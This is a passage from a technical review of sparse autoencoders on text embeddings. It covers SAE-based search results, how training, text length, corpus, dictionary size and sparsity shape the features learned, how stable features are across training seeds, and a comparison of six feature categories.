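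This example came from a larger test with six collections of 10,000 texts each and 30 to 50 queries per collection. All the queries described properties of a text, such as its tone, format or reasoning style. The SAE search generally matched or beat the alternatives, including a stronger form of ordinary search in which a language model first writes phrases that a matching text might contain. For the loop query, the language model could write a repetitive phrase, which would remove much of ordinary search's disadvantage.

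The SAE search worked best on chatbot answers, on reasoning written by a language model, and on the Pile. Jiang and colleagues note that these texts resemble the chatbot conversations the SAE was trained on. When they relabeled all the features using texts from the Pile and from chatbot conversations, the search improved on similar collections. Chatbots sometimes get stuck in loops, so an SAE trained on their conversations has examples from which to learn a feature for repetition. An SAE trained on Wikipedia sentences would probably have no such feature, and the query would fail even if the embedding model represented repetition well.

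### The model and the length of the text

Training a model for search changes what an SAE can extract from it. Clavié and colleagues applied their method to BERT, without any search training, and to two single-vector search models, Contriever and Nomic. Over 15 search collections, BERT's features had an average score of 0.245, well below the 0.419 of classical word-based search. Contriever's features scored 0.474 and Nomic's 0.526. This suggests that search training makes features for subjects and related words more useful, but the researchers did not compare the types of feature in BERT with those in the search models.

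The length of the text probably matters too, because a single word affects a short text more than a long one. Suppose an embedding is the average of its token vectors. If an opening "Despite" adds 1 to a single token along one direction, its strength in the embedding of an n-token text is 1/n. If the text's subject adds 1 to half the tokens along another direction, its strength is 1/2 at any length. As in the tense example, a feature can reduce the squared reconstruction error by at most the square of the property's strength, which is 1/n² for "Despite" and 1/4 for the subject.

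| Text | Strength of "Despite" | Possible reduction | Strength of the subject | Possible reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Sentence of 10 tokens | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Abstract of 200 tokens | 0.005 | 0.000025 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A feature for the subject is worth 25 times as much as one for "Despite" in the sentence, and 10,000 times as much in the abstract. On a single token, a feature for a word can count as much as one for a subject. This fits the published examples, in which features for words are common at the token level, present at the sentence level, and rare among those that O'Neill and colleagues published for abstracts. However, these studies also used different models and corpora. To isolate the effect of length, one could use the same model to embed a set of abstracts both whole and sentence by sentence, then train an SAE on each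 set of embeddings.

### Corpus, dictionary size and sparsity

The corpus changes the mix even when the embedding model stays the same. Papadimitriou and colleagues varied the proportions of pictures and text in their training data. With more text, the SAE learned more features specific to text, but the most heavily used features changed little. For text embeddings, adding source code or poetry to the corpus could similarly produce more features for code or verse. Cleaning the corpus can remove features, as with the bullets and web addresses that Shin and Kim filtered out.

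Dictionary size affects the mix if features split more in some categories than in others. Topics can split almost indefinitely, from law to contracts to leases, while a feature for question marks has fewer obvious parts. Suppose a small dictionary has 500 topic features and 500 others. If each topic feature splits into five in a larger dictionary and the others stay whole, the topics' share rises from 50% to 83%, even though the embedding hasn't changed. A category's share therefore applies only to a particular dictionary size.

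Sparsity can change which category a feature seems to belong to, because an activation is zero unless the score is high enough. Suppose a feature's direction represents baking. English sentences about baking score between 0.30 and 0.36 on it, French ones score between 0.26 and 0.31, and the feature needs a score of about 0.32 to be among the top k. It is active only on English sentences, so a labeler might call it "baking in English", although sentences in the two languages score similarly on its direction.

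Papadimitriou and colleagues found this effect in image-text embeddings. Nearly all the heavily used features were active almost exclusively on either images or text, yet the directions of many features barely separated the two. So when a feature seems to belong to one language or format, it helps to check its raw scores as well as its activations.

### Features that return and features that don't

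An SAE starts training from random numbers, so a different random start, or seed, can produce a different dictionary. If a feature appears in only one of several runs, its label may still be accurate, but the feature is weaker evidence of how the embedding model organizes information. Researchers usually compare two runs by matching each feature in one to the feature in the other with the most similar direction.

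| Study | Source of the vectors | Dictionary size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* | Llama 3 8B, tokens | 131,000 | 30% of features shared |
| Papadimitriou and colleagues | Image-text embeddings | 4,096 | Average similarity of 0.16 for all features, 0.92 for the 512 most used |
| Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | GPT-2, tokens | 16,384 | An average feature returns in 75% of other runs |
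| Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* | Pythia-70M, tokens | 8,192 | 64% of features return in both other runs |

These results are not directly comparable because the studies used different models, dictionary sizes and rules for what counts as a match. None of them used embeddings from a text-only search model. Clavié and colleagues trained each SAE five times but report only the average search scores, not whether the same features appeared each time.

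The number of active features has a large effect on how many features return in another run. Lim and colleagues' 64% is for 64 active features per token. The share fell to 56% with 128 and to 3% with 256. Most of the features in that last dictionary were dead or nearly so, but even among the others only about 16% returned. Pythia-70M's vectors have 512 dimensions, twice the 256 active features. Shin and Kim's SAE is far sparser, with 32 active features for 1,024 dimensions. But Kim and colleagues' SAE for multilingual search had about 3,450 active features per text, so its individual language features might not return in another run even if the improvement in search did.

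Longer training also helped. Lim and colleagues compared features that returned in both other runs with features that returned in neither. The first group grew from 15% of the total after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion. The type of SAE also matters. Paulo and Belrose found that top-k SAEs depended more on the seed than SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity. Shin and Kim used top-k, as did O'Neill and colleagues.

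The image-text results suggest that common features return and rare ones change, but frequency alone seems to be a weak guide to which features return. Papadimitriou and colleagues ranked features by their average activation over all inputs, which depends on both how often a feature is active and how strongly. Lim and colleagues measured the two separately. When a feature that returned was compared with one that didn't, the returning feature was more frequent in 61% of cases and more strongly active in 78%. Frequency may be a better guide than this result suggests, because the researchers excluded the rarest features.

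The best single predictor of whether a feature returned in another run, at 82%, was how close its direction was to its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. Features with closer neighbors returned more often, although the researchers had expected them to return less often because they would be easier to swap for one another. Most of the matched features seem to be the same feature, not just directions that happen to be close, because they were active on nearly the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90. If this holds for text embeddings, a topic feature with many close relatives should be more likely to return than an isolated one.

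### Word fragments, phrases and changing sets of features

Features that reappear across training runs also differ in kind from those that don't. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs that differed only in their seed, then compared stable features, which reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, with unstable ones, which reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable features were active less than half as often, and their descriptions were mostly about surface form, such as punctuation, capital letters and fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone.

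Features for topics and grammatical constructions may therefore be more reproducible than features for first letters or dashes. The evidence comes from GPT-2's token vectors, though, and a whole-text embedding may contain few word fragments. The descriptions of unstable features also scored lower when tested, so some of these features may have a broader meaning that the labeling model missed.

Unstable features are not just noise. As a group, they cover much the same part of the vector space in every run, but each run divides that part differently. For example, one run might learn the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another might learn these:

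(⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔)

The directions within each set are at right angles to each other, and both sets span the same three dimensions. But the highest cosine between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 0.67, below the usual matching threshold of 0.7, so none of the features would count as appearing in both sets.

This is likely to happen with number features. If an embedding model arranges numbers along a curve, one run might divide the curve into "12 or 13" and "14 or 15", and another into "11 or 12" and "13 or 14". The embeddings would contain the same information about numbers in both cases, but Lee's "12 or 13" feature would be missing from the second dictionary.

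Unstable features also matter less individually. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features from the reconstruction made it and GPT-2's predictions much worse. Removing four times as many unstable features had little effect on either. They also pooled features from several runs and built a new dictionary from those that recurred most often. After a little more training, this dictionary reconstructed the vectors almost as well as an ordinary one.

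Stability across training runs is a useful filter, but a feature can also reappear in every run because of regularities in the text itself. This matters because the experiments with untrained networks also produced well-labeled features. Training several SAEs on the same text embeddings and sorting their features by category would show which of Lee's six kinds reappear. Repeating this with an untrained embedding model would be even more informative.

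### The six categories side by side

The table compares the categories using only evidence from whole-text embeddings.

| Category | Typical feature | Strongest evidence | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | "Periodicity in astronomical data" | In O'Neill and colleagues' searches, a judge could identify which feature they had changed more accurately than after a rewritten query | Shared vocabulary, or the conventions of one source |
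| Sentiment and tone | Extreme enthusiasm in restaurant reviews | Movva and colleagues' features predicted clicks on headlines for the same article, where a topic model found little | Emotional subject matter, or punctuation |
| Wording and rhetoric | An opening "Despite" | Shin and Kim's quotation feature is active on two sentences that share almost no words | A single word or a colon, with no rhetorical function |
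| Grammar and layout | Interrogative sentence structure | Lee's edit turned a heading into a question with the word order of a question | The question mark alone, or technical discussion |
| Numbers and dates | "Reference to Number 21" | The feature is active on both a shirt number and a death toll | The digits "21", with no sense of quantity |
| Languages and code | "Written in French language" | Kim and colleagues improved multilingual search by switching language features off, while reconstruction alone had little effect | Any foreign text, a script, or the average difference between languages |
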